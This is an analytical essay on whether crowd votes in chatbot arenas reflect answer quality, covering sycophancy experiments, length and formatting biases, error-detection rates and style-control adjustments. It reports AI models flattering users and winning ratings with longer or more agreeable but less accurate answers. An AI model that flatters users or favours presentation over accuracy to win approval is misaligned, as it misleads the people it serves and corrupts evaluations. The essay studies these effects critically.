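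The update also brought user feedback into training, through an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. If users' ratings favour agreeable answers, using them in both training and testing is risky, because the bias that makes the model more sycophantic also makes it look good in tests.

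An arena vote is also short-term feedback, and the side-by-side comparisons in OpenAI's tests are much like arena battles. But OpenAI published no figures from those tests, and the update combined several changes, so we cannot use the case to estimate how many votes sycophancy gains. We also cannot conclude that subject experts would vote differently from the crowd, because the testers specialized in how models behave rather than in subjects such as medicine or law.

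### Experiments on sycophantic answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all four, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified.

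Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher for quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or about 9% to 15%. They were also more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently did not realise that it was siding with them.

One experiment, described in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), separated sycophancy from warmth. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend, using phrases such as "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. Each of the 804 participants read a reply that was either sycophantic or not, and either warm or neutral in style. Sycophancy raised the quality ratings, but the warm style made no significant difference.

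Arena's tone analysis could not make this comparison because the content of the answers varied along with their tone. In personal disputes, at least, people seem to care more about whether the reply takes their side than about how friendly it sounds. But with 804 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of warmth as small as Arena's coefficients suggest.

These experiments also compared approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of blame as much as a liking for flattery.

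Two experiments from late 2026 used finer distinctions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Perceived warmth was highest at the middle level, where the reply supported the user but remained balanced. In most conditions it fell once the replies became sycophantic. Participants also noticed the difference, rating the sycophantic replies as more sycophantic than the critical ones.

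Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. But after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version was right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version on 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%.

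In a separate study, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. It also scored lower for respect than the other three, although it had been instructed to remain respectful. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on satisfaction, respect or trust. One reason may be that the baseline was already quite sycophantic. On one test, it agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time, whereas a neutral model would have agreed about half the time.

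Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, so people may have disliked the objective version because it disagreed with them or because of its tone. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants who gave the objective version low ratings were not choosing less accurate answers over more accurate ones.

Together, the experiments suggest that people penalise a reply for criticising or contradicting them more than they reward it for extra flattery. If arena voters behave the same way, a model would lose votes by being blunt but gain few by going from agreeable to fawning. However, participants in all of them judged one reply or one chatbot at a time rather than comparing two in a battle, and flattery may be easier to spot next to a plain answer.

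### Courtesy as part of good service

One could argue that voters are right to reward courtesy because it is part of good service. A doctor who explains a diagnosis kindly does a better job than one who delivers it coldly, because the patient is more likely to listen and ask questions. Rudeness can also put people off asking, and accurate answers are then of little use to them. Kabir and colleagues cite earlier research in which rude comments on Stack Overflow discouraged novices from posting questions.

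This argument works well when both answers are equally accurate. If the pupil who thought 91 was prime prefers a gentle correction to a curt one, her vote helps show which model served her better, though not which was more accurate.

The argument is weaker when voters prefer a polite answer despite a mistake in it. Someone writing a letter of condolence might reasonably accept a small mistake in exchange for a kinder draft, but someone asking about the dose of a medicine should not. Voters can only make that trade knowingly if they notice the mistake.

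Sycophancy can leave users worse off by their own standards. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received sycophantic replies about a dispute became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Someone who hoped to save a friendship may have rated the sycophantic reply higher even though it made saving the friendship less likely.

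Neither votes alone nor Arena's tone labels can distinguish courtesy from sycophancy. A friendly correction and a friendly falsehood would both count as positive, so adjusting for tone would lower the scores of polite models as well as flattering ones. A better test is to push back on a correct answer, as Naveed and Fain did, and see whether the model changes it. A courteous model can pass by politely explaining its answer again, such as why 91 is not prime.

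## Why a less accurate answer can win the vote

The argument that less accurate answers win votes has three premises: voters often miss errors; those who do rely on cues they can see at a glance, such as length; and those cues sometimes favour the less accurate answer. A preference for longer or more agreeable answers does not by itself favour less accurate ones.

If all three are true, some votes will go to the less accurate answer, though a few such votes would hardly change a leaderboard. Whether the more accurate answer loses more often than it wins depends on the size of each effect.

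### A model of one battle

Suppose again that a pupil asks whether 91 is prime. One answer is short and correct. The other is longer and wrongly adds that the next prime is 93. A voter spots the error with probability d and then votes for the short answer. A voter who misses it picks the longer answer with probability p. The short answer therefore gets the votes of everyone who spots the error, plus a share of the rest:

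P(short correct answer wins) = d + (1 − d)(1 − p)

Suppose the longer of two answers contains an error. Let d be the share of voters who spot the error and choose the short answer, and let p be the share of the remaining voters who choose the long one. If p is 0.6 and 30% of voters spot the error, the short answer gets their votes and 40% of the rest, or 58% in all. If only 10% spot it, the short answer gets 46% and loses. The two answers tie when d = 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 0.17 when p is 0.6.

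| Chance of picking the longer answer after missing the error (p) | Share of voters who must spot the error for an even result (d) |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 |

The 0.56 in the top row is Arena's estimate for an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival. It averages over all voters, including any who noticed errors, so it is only a rough guide to p.

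A longer but less accurate answer can win only if more than half of voters miss its error, assuming those who spot it choose the accurate answer. Even if everyone who missed the error chose the longer answer, the vote would be tied once half the voters spotted it. If those who miss the error choose the longer answer 67% of the time, at least about 75% of voters must miss it for that answer to win. If they choose the longer answer 56% of the time, the threshold rises to about 89%.

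The model leaves out ties and assumes that spotting an error always decides the vote. A pupil who knows that 93 is 3 times 31 might still prefer the longer answer for its explanation of the method. The model also leaves out false alarms, in which a voter mistakes a correct statement for an error. These would help the inaccurate answer, so d is best read as the detection rate after subtracting false alarms.

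### How often people spot errors

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some groups had multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and another had trivia. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

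The researchers then calculated how often a person gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model, whereas the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

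A score of 0.59 implies that d is roughly 0.18, because someone who spots an error with probability d and otherwise guesses will pick the correct answer with probability d + (1 − d)/2. That is close to the break-even point when p is 0.6, so a short correct answer and a long incorrect one would each get about half the votes.

Arena voters could do better than these participants. They see two answers side by side, so if one gives 93 as the next prime and the other gives 97, they know that at least one is wrong. They also choose their own questions and can ask about subjects they know, whereas most of the participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects they saw. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a January 2026 thread on the forum Hacker News, the user aucisson_masque described testing models on niche subjects in which mistakes were easy to spot. Another user, Sharlin, replied that there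 was no reason to think such voters were typical.

Checking answers also helps. The programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues, who could search the web and run code, missed 39% of incorrect answers. That corresponds to a d of about 0.6, which is above every break-even point in the table.

People who miss an error often don't realize they might have missed one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a fact-checking experiment, people given an AI explanation or retrieved evidence were fairly confident even when they judged wrongly, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking voters to abstain when unsure would therefore prevent only some of their mistakes. Taking more time did not reliably help either. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.10 overall and −0.54 among people who had only an AI explanation, perhaps because they spent longest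 on the claims they found hardest.

In these studies, d ranges from under 0.2 to about 0.6, a difference that decides whether the accurate answer wins. Estimating d for Arena would require independently checking both answers in a sample of real battles and recording which errors each voter noticed.

### Length as a cue to strength

Psychologists studied length as a cue long before chatbots existed. According to psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic model, people often put little effort into judging whether a message is valid and rely instead on surface features, such as its length and number of arguments. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) list "argument length equals argument strength" among the everyday rules people use, sometimes without realising it. If strong cases usually take longer to explain than weak ones, length is a fair guide for someone who has no better evidence.

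Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model similarly predicts that people examine arguments closely when they have both the motivation and the ability, and depend more on simple cues when they lack either. A visitor to an arena may have little reason to check an answer carefully, and may not know how to if the subject is unfamiliar.

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo found that people who seemed to be taking mental shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. But nine arguments usually contain more substance than three. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), Chaiken found that readers who had a reason to pay attention, because they expected to discuss the topic later, were also more persuaded by six arguments than by two, perhaps because the extra arguments gave them more reasons to agree.

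Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, avoided this problem by making the arguments longer without adding new ones. They gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list what they knew about preserving the environment, and two more to list what they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. The interview contained three strong or three weak arguments, in a long version of about 160 words or a short version of 70 to 85. The long and short versions gave essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated them as similarly strong.

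The long version moved opinion about 1.5 points further than the short one on a 15-point scale among the students who had listed the least, but only about 0.1 points further among those who had listed the most. Strong arguments moved the students who had listed the most about 1.1 points further than weak ones.

The argument about voting predicts this pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. Each group had only about 40 students, and the overall test of whether length affected the groups differently was not statistically significant.

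The students' other ratings raise a further doubt. Wood and colleagues asked them how strong, convincing and well thought out the message was. Even the least knowledgeable students rated the weak arguments far below the strong ones. Length affected how far these students changed their minds, but it made no significant difference to anyone's ratings of the arguments. Voting on which answer is better seems closer to rating arguments than to changing one's opinion. However, the students considered the speaker slightly more expert when he spoke at length, and an arena voter might well favour the answer that sounds more expert.

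In a second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of AI explanations. Some were bare statements of about nine words that gave only an answer and how sure the model was. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with bare statements, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, not a reliable difference.

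Those scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied how sure the model sounded regardless of whether it was right. Participants trusted an answer more when the model said it was sure. Sounding certain can therefore also mislead people, and Findeis and colleagues found that confidence was among the traits Arena's voters favoured most.

Not all psychologists accept that people process cues and arguments differently. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued for a single route to persuasion instead of two. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005), in *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion*, suggested that earlier experiments had confused the type of information with how hard it was to process and when it appeared. The dispute makes little difference to arenas, because either way a voter can see which answer is longer before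 reading a word, but has to read and perhaps do some arithmetic to find a mistake in the ninth sentence.

This research does not give a value for p, because participants judged one message or answer at a time, and their confidence or agreement does not translate directly into votes between two answers. To measure p, researchers would need to show people pairs of answers, find out who had missed the error, and count only those people's votes.

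### Answers with deliberate errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) set length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in 12 ways each. Some answers were correct, while others contained one minor factual error, several minor errors, several major errors, or mistakes in spelling or grammar. Each type came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. They then checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit the description.

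The crowd consisted of 377 American workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They judged 5,280 pairs of answers, choosing the better one or a tie. A separate group of 20 "experts" judged 200 of the pairs. Each expert had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not selected for knowledge of the subjects in the questions.

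The votes produced the following Elo ratings, which use the same 400-point scale as Arena's scores.

| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor error, long | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| Several major errors, long | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, equivalent to winning about 58% of the time. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, equivalent to winning about 69% of the time.

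These ratings give rough values for d and p. When two answers are equally long, only errors should affect the vote. The crowd's ratings imply that a long correct answer would beat a long one with major errors 59% of the time, which gives a d of 0.19. The experts' ratings imply 83%, which gives a d of 0.65. When both answers are correct, only length should affect the vote, and the longer one would win 67% of the time with the crowd and 68% with the experts. With p at 0.67, the break-even value of d is 0.25. The crowd's d is below that value, and the experts' is well above it.

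On this calculation, the experts liked length about as much as the crowd did but did better because they caught more errors. Their ratings are imprecise, though, since each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons on average. Wu and Aji also report that the experts had the weakest preference for longer answers across all the pairs.

Inattention probably explains the crowd's low detection rate better than lack of knowledge does. Wu and Aji had left out questions that required expertise, and some of the major errors were absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Workers could vote after 20 seconds, which is less time than most people need to read two 100-word answers. Arena's visitors are unpaid and ask their own questions, so they may read more carefully, but they don't have to.

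Some of the votes for long answers may have been reasonable, since a 100-word answer with a few mistakes might still contain more good advice than a correct 50-word one. To allow for this, Wu and Aji ran a second round in which workers rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Asking workers to judge accuracy separately did not make them better at it. For accuracy, they gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers with several major errors a score of 955, which is practically a tie.

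The experiment shows how people vote when the longer answer is the less accurate one, but not how often that happens in real battles, because the researchers decided which answers contained errors. If the shorter answer contains the error, the preference for length helps the accurate answer. Suppose 10% of voters spot the error and choose the accurate answer, and 60% of the rest choose the longer answer. If errors are equally likely to be in either answer, the accurate answer wins 55% of the votes. It loses its majority only if more than about 78% of the errors are in the longer answer.

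### When clinicians vote

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined answers that nobody had deliberately altered. They used the MOOVE platform, where clinicians compare two unlabelled answers to a medical question, choose the better one, and score answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A score of −1 or below means the answer is misleading, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable. The data include 26,804 votes from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, on answers from 13 models. Unlike a crowd in the sense used here, these voters are known to be clinicians.

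Winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. Longer answers also failed on accuracy more often (49.6%, compared with 24.1% of shorter ones). Among shorter answers, models that won more votes tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62, but among longer answers there was almost no correlation (0.01).

Difficult cases probably produce both longer answers and more mistakes, which could explain the apparent conflict between length and accuracy on which the argument depends. The failure rates are also hard to reconcile. On harmlessness, shorter answers failed 22.6% of the time and longer ones 49.7%, yet no model in the paper's main table has a failure rate above 18.0%.

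In the paper's best-known result, Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between a model's preference rank and its rate of failure on harmlessness. Rank 1 is the most preferred, so this would mean that the more popular models failed more often. But the scores and failure rates of the 12 models in the main table have a correlation close to zero. The paper also contrasts the 18.0% failure rate of the most preferred model with 7.2% for "a more conservative model", but that model was the second most preferred. The models also did not all answer the same questions, and some had more of the difficult cases that involve images.

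In about 5,200 individual votes, the clinician who voted had scored both answers. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored as more accurate in about 61% of these votes and the less accurate one in only 2.1%. The two answers had equal accuracy scores in the remaining 37% or so. Only 4.0% of votes went to the answer scored as less harmless.

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 39% of votes the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other. But nearly all of these were ties on accuracy, and a clinician who considers two answers equally accurate has to choose on some other basis. In their regressions, length, clarity and completeness together predicted votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551, on a measure of fit with a maximum of 1). They classify all three as surface features, but completeness is a matter of substance in medicine, where leaving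 out a warning sign can be dangerous.

The 2.1% figure supports one of the model's assumptions, that people who notice an error vote against the answer containing it. It doesn't measure how many errors they missed. The same person scored the answers and cast the vote, so an answer with a mistake she overlooked would get both a high score and her vote. Another clinician would have to score the answers independently to reveal such cases.

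### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and expert reviewers to AI developers, said in a post about Arena that it had examined 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It described visitors as skimming for two seconds and then clicking on their favourite.

The post gives two examples. In one, visitors chose between two accounts of when Dorothy says a particular line in *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer placed it at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, voters preferred the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter for the rectangular pan would be nearly twice as much as the round pan needs.

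Both cases show that an answer with a plain factual error can win a real vote. Voters did not need expertise to spot the errors. As wongarsu pointed out in the Hacker News thread, anyone could have checked the answers by watching the first half hour of the film or cutting the two shapes out of paper.

The 52% is much harder to interpret. A random sample of 500 votes would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points, but Surge AI does not say how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or what counted as disagreement. If a reviewer thought two answers were equally good and the visitor slightly preferred one, that could count as a disagreement even though neither person missed an error. The post also includes no timing data to support the two-second figure.

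Surge AI has a commercial interest, which the commenter htrp raised in the same thread. It sells experts' work as an alternative to unpaid volunteers' work, and it publishes its own rankings, such as *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tax work. This interest is a good reason to want the full list of 500 votes and the reviewers' verdicts before relying on the percentage, though it does not make the two examples wrong.

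### Whether rankings can survive missed errors

Defenders of arenas can accept that some votes go to the wrong answer and still argue that the rankings are reliable. In the Hacker News thread, coderenegade argued that voters do not need to be experts as long as they are right more than half the time. The reasoning is that, with enough votes, even a slight tendency among voters to choose the better answer will show in the rankings.

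Wu and Aji's results give this some support. Although the crowd caught few errors, its ratings of the four types of long answer fell steadily as the errors became more serious, from 1,091 for correct answers to 1,025 for those with several major errors.

Suppose two models present their answers equally well and at the same length, but one is always correct and the other makes an error in 10% of its answers. If voters spot 30% of the errors, the accurate model wins 51.5% of battles, a lead of about 10 points on Arena's scale. If they spot only 10%, the lead shrinks to 3 or 4 points, which would take a lot of votes to detect.

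A less accurate model can win the vote if it also writes longer answers. Suppose voters who see no error choose the longer answer 60% of the time. In the 90% of battles where both answers are correct, the more accurate model wins only 40% of the time. In the other 10%, it wins 58% of the time. Overall, it wins about 42% of battles and ranks some 57 Elo points below its less accurate rival. More votes would make this ranking look more certain without correcting it.

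Another version of the reply, that errors are now too rare to affect the rankings much, is true for two models with similar error rates. But when errors are rare, accuracy decides few battles, and length and other cues have more influence on the rest. In this example, even if voters spotted every error, the accurate model would win only 46% of battles. It would reach 50% only if its rival made mistakes in one answer out of six.

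## Whether adjusting for length and formatting recovers quality

Style control can sometimes correct a misleading ranking. In one example, an accurate model ranks about 57 points below a wordier rival whose answers win 60% of the time when voters see no error. If other battles give the regression the correct length coefficient (0.405 here), the adjustment puts the accurate model about 13 points ahead. With Arena's 2025 coefficient of 0.238, it would still be about 16 points behind.

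The method is based on the claim that the score reflects substance once the regression has subtracted the effect of presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in the August 2024 post *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and expected the adjusted scores to be "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". Scale AI likewise wants its adjusted rankings to reflect "underlying capabilities". This works only if the coefficients capture the votes an answer wins through presentation alone, and leave out the votes it deserves for being fuller or clearer.

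### When the longer answer covers more

Suppose visitors ask how to get mould off bathroom tiles. Every model recommends diluted bleach, and some answers add a paragraph warning against mixing it with vinegar, because that releases chlorine gas. Voters value the warning and don't care about length. An answer with the warning beats one without it 60% of the time, and the extra paragraph makes the answer one standard deviation longer.

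Most models include the warning in about half of their answers. In battles between these models, the longer answer wins 60% of the time, so the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.405. Model A always includes the warning and model B never does. A wins 60% of their battles, which is a lead of 70 points. The regression attributes the whole lead to length and gives the two models the same score, which removes a real difference in quality.

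Now suppose the extra paragraph is a history of bleach, and voters choose the longer answer because it looks thorough. The lengths and votes are the same as before, so the regression again produces a tie. This time the tie is fair, at least for a reader who only wanted to know how to clean tiles.

In a third version, A's extra paragraph advises adding vinegar to make the bleach work better, and most voters miss the danger. A and B tie again, although A's advice could put someone in hospital. A ranking by accuracy would place A well below B, but no term in the regression measures accuracy. It uses only the models' identities, a few text features and the votes.

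The adjustment also depends on which features are counted as style. LMSYS (2024) mentioned that the regression could include words associated with refusals. Adjusting for these words would raise the score of a model that refuses reasonable questions, though few users would consider such refusals a matter of style. Li and colleagues accepted that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

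In Scale AI's report, adjusting for markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth place to joint fifth. The model had not used markdown consistently when Scale AI ran it through the developer interface. The adjustment seems reasonable, because the missing markdown probably had little to do with how well o3 reasons, and an instruction to use it might have fixed the problem.

Adjusting for loading time is harder to defend. It moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from joint second to seventh. But Scale AI also found that thinking versions of Claude models beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If models take longest on the questions where thinking helps most, the adjustment removes some of the benefit of thinking along with any preference voters have for slow answers.

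### The French votes

*What Wins a Vote?*, published in September 2026 by Simonas Zilinskas of Compar:IA and two colleagues at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL, examines far more features than Arena's adjustment does. It covers 116 models and 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner. The main regression uses the 127,092 battles with complete measurements. The researchers counted only the text on the screen at the moment of the vote, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

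Besides length and markdown, the researchers measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. Vocabulary variety is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "The number is prime and the number is odd" has nine words, six of them different, which gives 0.67. The researchers averaged this share over a 50-word window that moves through the answer, so a long answer doesn't score lower just because words recur more often in longer texts.

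| Feature | Change in the odds of winning per standard deviation | An even contest becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

The effect of length looks much weaker here than in Arena's data, where one standard deviation went with 27% higher odds, but the two figures use different units. Compar:IA's analysis uses the raw difference in tokens, while Arena divides that difference by the combined length. Compar:IA's regression also includes a second measure of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words in the answer. That ratio falls almost automatically as answers get longer, so it probably absorbs part of the effect of length.

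The coefficient for bold depends heavily on what else is in the regression. Bold was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning on its own, 19.0% with the other four formatting features included, and 11.0% with length and language added as well. The coefficient shrinks because these features usually appear together.

### Signs of bias and signs of quality

The results for length fit the idea that voters want complete answers. Among battles with shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 59%. Among battles with longer answers, the increase in odds was only 6.3%. Longer answers have probably covered the main points already, so extra length is less likely to add something the reader needed.

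Relative length could also explain this pattern. Adding 300 tokens doubles the length of a 300-token answer but makes a 1,500-token answer only a fifth longer. If voters notice only when one answer is much longer than the other, they would react more strongly to the added text when answers are short, even if that text were padding.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after two or more. The figures for length and vocabulary variety also fell, from 10.9% to 7.7% and from 16.2% to 13.7%, but those declines could be due to chance.

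One explanation is that people rely on appearance when they have little else to go on. After several exchanges, a voter has seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so bold text may carry less weight. If so, part of the preference for bold text is a bias when votes are used to judge accuracy. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may ask different questions or have more reason to read closely. The number of exchanges also does not measure how carefully they read.

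There is also evidence that formatting helps readers. Zilinskas and his colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, on headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials. On average, the cues helped people remember and apply the material. If bold text does the same in a chatbot's answer, it is part of what makes the answer useful. But people choosing between two answers are not in the same position as students. The meta-analysis also did not find that the cues helped beginners more than people who already knew the subject.

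Votes suggest that people like some formatting where it has a purpose. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text was associated with higher odds of winning in all 14 subjects examined and in eight of nine kinds of task. The exception was translation, where the odds were 11.8% lower, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers sorted the tasks by keywords and had not validated the method, so these differences between tasks are only suggestive.

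The models that voters preferred also tended to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. Better models may organise their answers better, or formatting may have won some models extra votes. The correlation cannot separate these explanations because the ratings come from the votes that formatting may have influenced.

### Comparing the rankings with outside tests

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and Mistral Large 2512 fell 33. GPT-5.3, a more concise model, rose 43. Adjusting for formatting alone had a smaller effect overall but still moved Mistral Large 2512 from third to 24th.

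Large changes in a ranking are not evidence that it has improved. In the formatting-only version, the change in a model's rating had a correlation of −0.98 with how much formatting it used. The adjustment therefore lowered the ratings of the models that format most, as designed, and would have done so whether or not they deserved their votes.

A better check is to compare each ranking with tests that do not use votes. The researchers used six narrower tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

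| Outside test | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
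| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. If style control recovered ability from the votes, the correlations should have risen. But the differences are too uncertain to favour any of the rankings. On the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the change in correlation runs from −0.079 to +0.054 for the formatting adjustment and from −0.199 to +0.005 for the full adjustment. The seven results are also not independent, because many of the same models appear in several tests.

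The interval for the full adjustment only just includes a rise, so these data give slightly more reason to suspect that it removes something useful than to think it helps. This does not apply directly to Arena, which adjusts for length and markdown together. The French study compared one version that adjusted for length with another that also adjusted for vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. Tests of science and programming also don't cover everything a good answer needs, such as a clear explanation.

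The French rankings also matched Arena's slightly more closely after the formatting adjustment. The correlation with Arena's unadjusted overall ranking rose from 0.792 to 0.800, and with its style-controlled French ranking from 0.701 to 0.773. These differences are uncertain too, and Arena's rankings also come from votes. Two arenas that adjust for similar features might agree more closely for that reason alone.

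### GPT-5.3's jump to first place

Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own style control by default. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many people who follow AI would find the adjusted order more believable.

But that expectation comes from other tests and from the models' reputations. If people accept an adjustment because it puts the expected model first, the resulting ranking is not new evidence that the model should rank first. The Epoch comparison provides no evidence either, because neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 was among the 38 models matched to that index.

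Other results on the same leaderboard look less believable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.90 on the Epoch index and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.33, yet voters ranked Flash fifth and Pro 15th. The adjustment moved Flash to 12th and Pro to 27th, widening the gap from ten places to 15. If GPT-5.3's rise is evidence for style control, this wider gap is evidence against it.

The model with the higher raw rating has the lower formatting-adjusted rating in 7,273 of the study's battles, about 5% of the total. Independent reviewers could check the accuracy of both answers in a sample of these. If the model with the higher adjusted rating was more accurate in most of them, that would be much better evidence that adjustment recovers quality than the position of one famous model.

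### What to do with the adjusted rankings

Li and colleagues called style control "a first step" towards separating style from substance, and acknowledged that their analysis was only observational. The same post also made a stronger claim, that Arena now had "a way of separating the effect of writing style from the content". The French results support the more modest claim better.

Critics think the problem lies in the votes themselves. Surge AI says that statistical corrections cannot make up for bad votes. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article, is less dismissive and considers Arena's harder categories and private human evaluation better than the overall score. But it argues that "evaluating cutting-edge language models is a domain-expert task", which is neither cheap nor convenient.

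The critics are right that an adjustment cannot supply information that voters never had. If nobody notices that a model recommends mixing bleach and vinegar, no correction for length will reveal it. But adjustments can correct some biases in votes. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It found that these votes favoured the model on the left, and added a term to the regression to correct for this. An answer's position does not affect its accuracy or completeness, so this correction does not remove any real difference in quality.

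At the same time, Arena added a term for the advantage a model has when another model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In July 2025, LMArena had found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model. This adjustment is more debatable, because if models continue each other's answers more smoothly when they come from the same company, the user benefits and some of the advantage is deserved. Adjusting for length raises the same problem on a larger scale, since longer answers may also deserve some of their advantage.

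Zilinskas and his colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment removes. The gap between a model's two positions would show how much its rank depends on presentation, without implying that either position is the true one. This seems the most defensible policy on current evidence, but arenas would still have to choose which ranking to show first, and most visitors will probably look only at that one.

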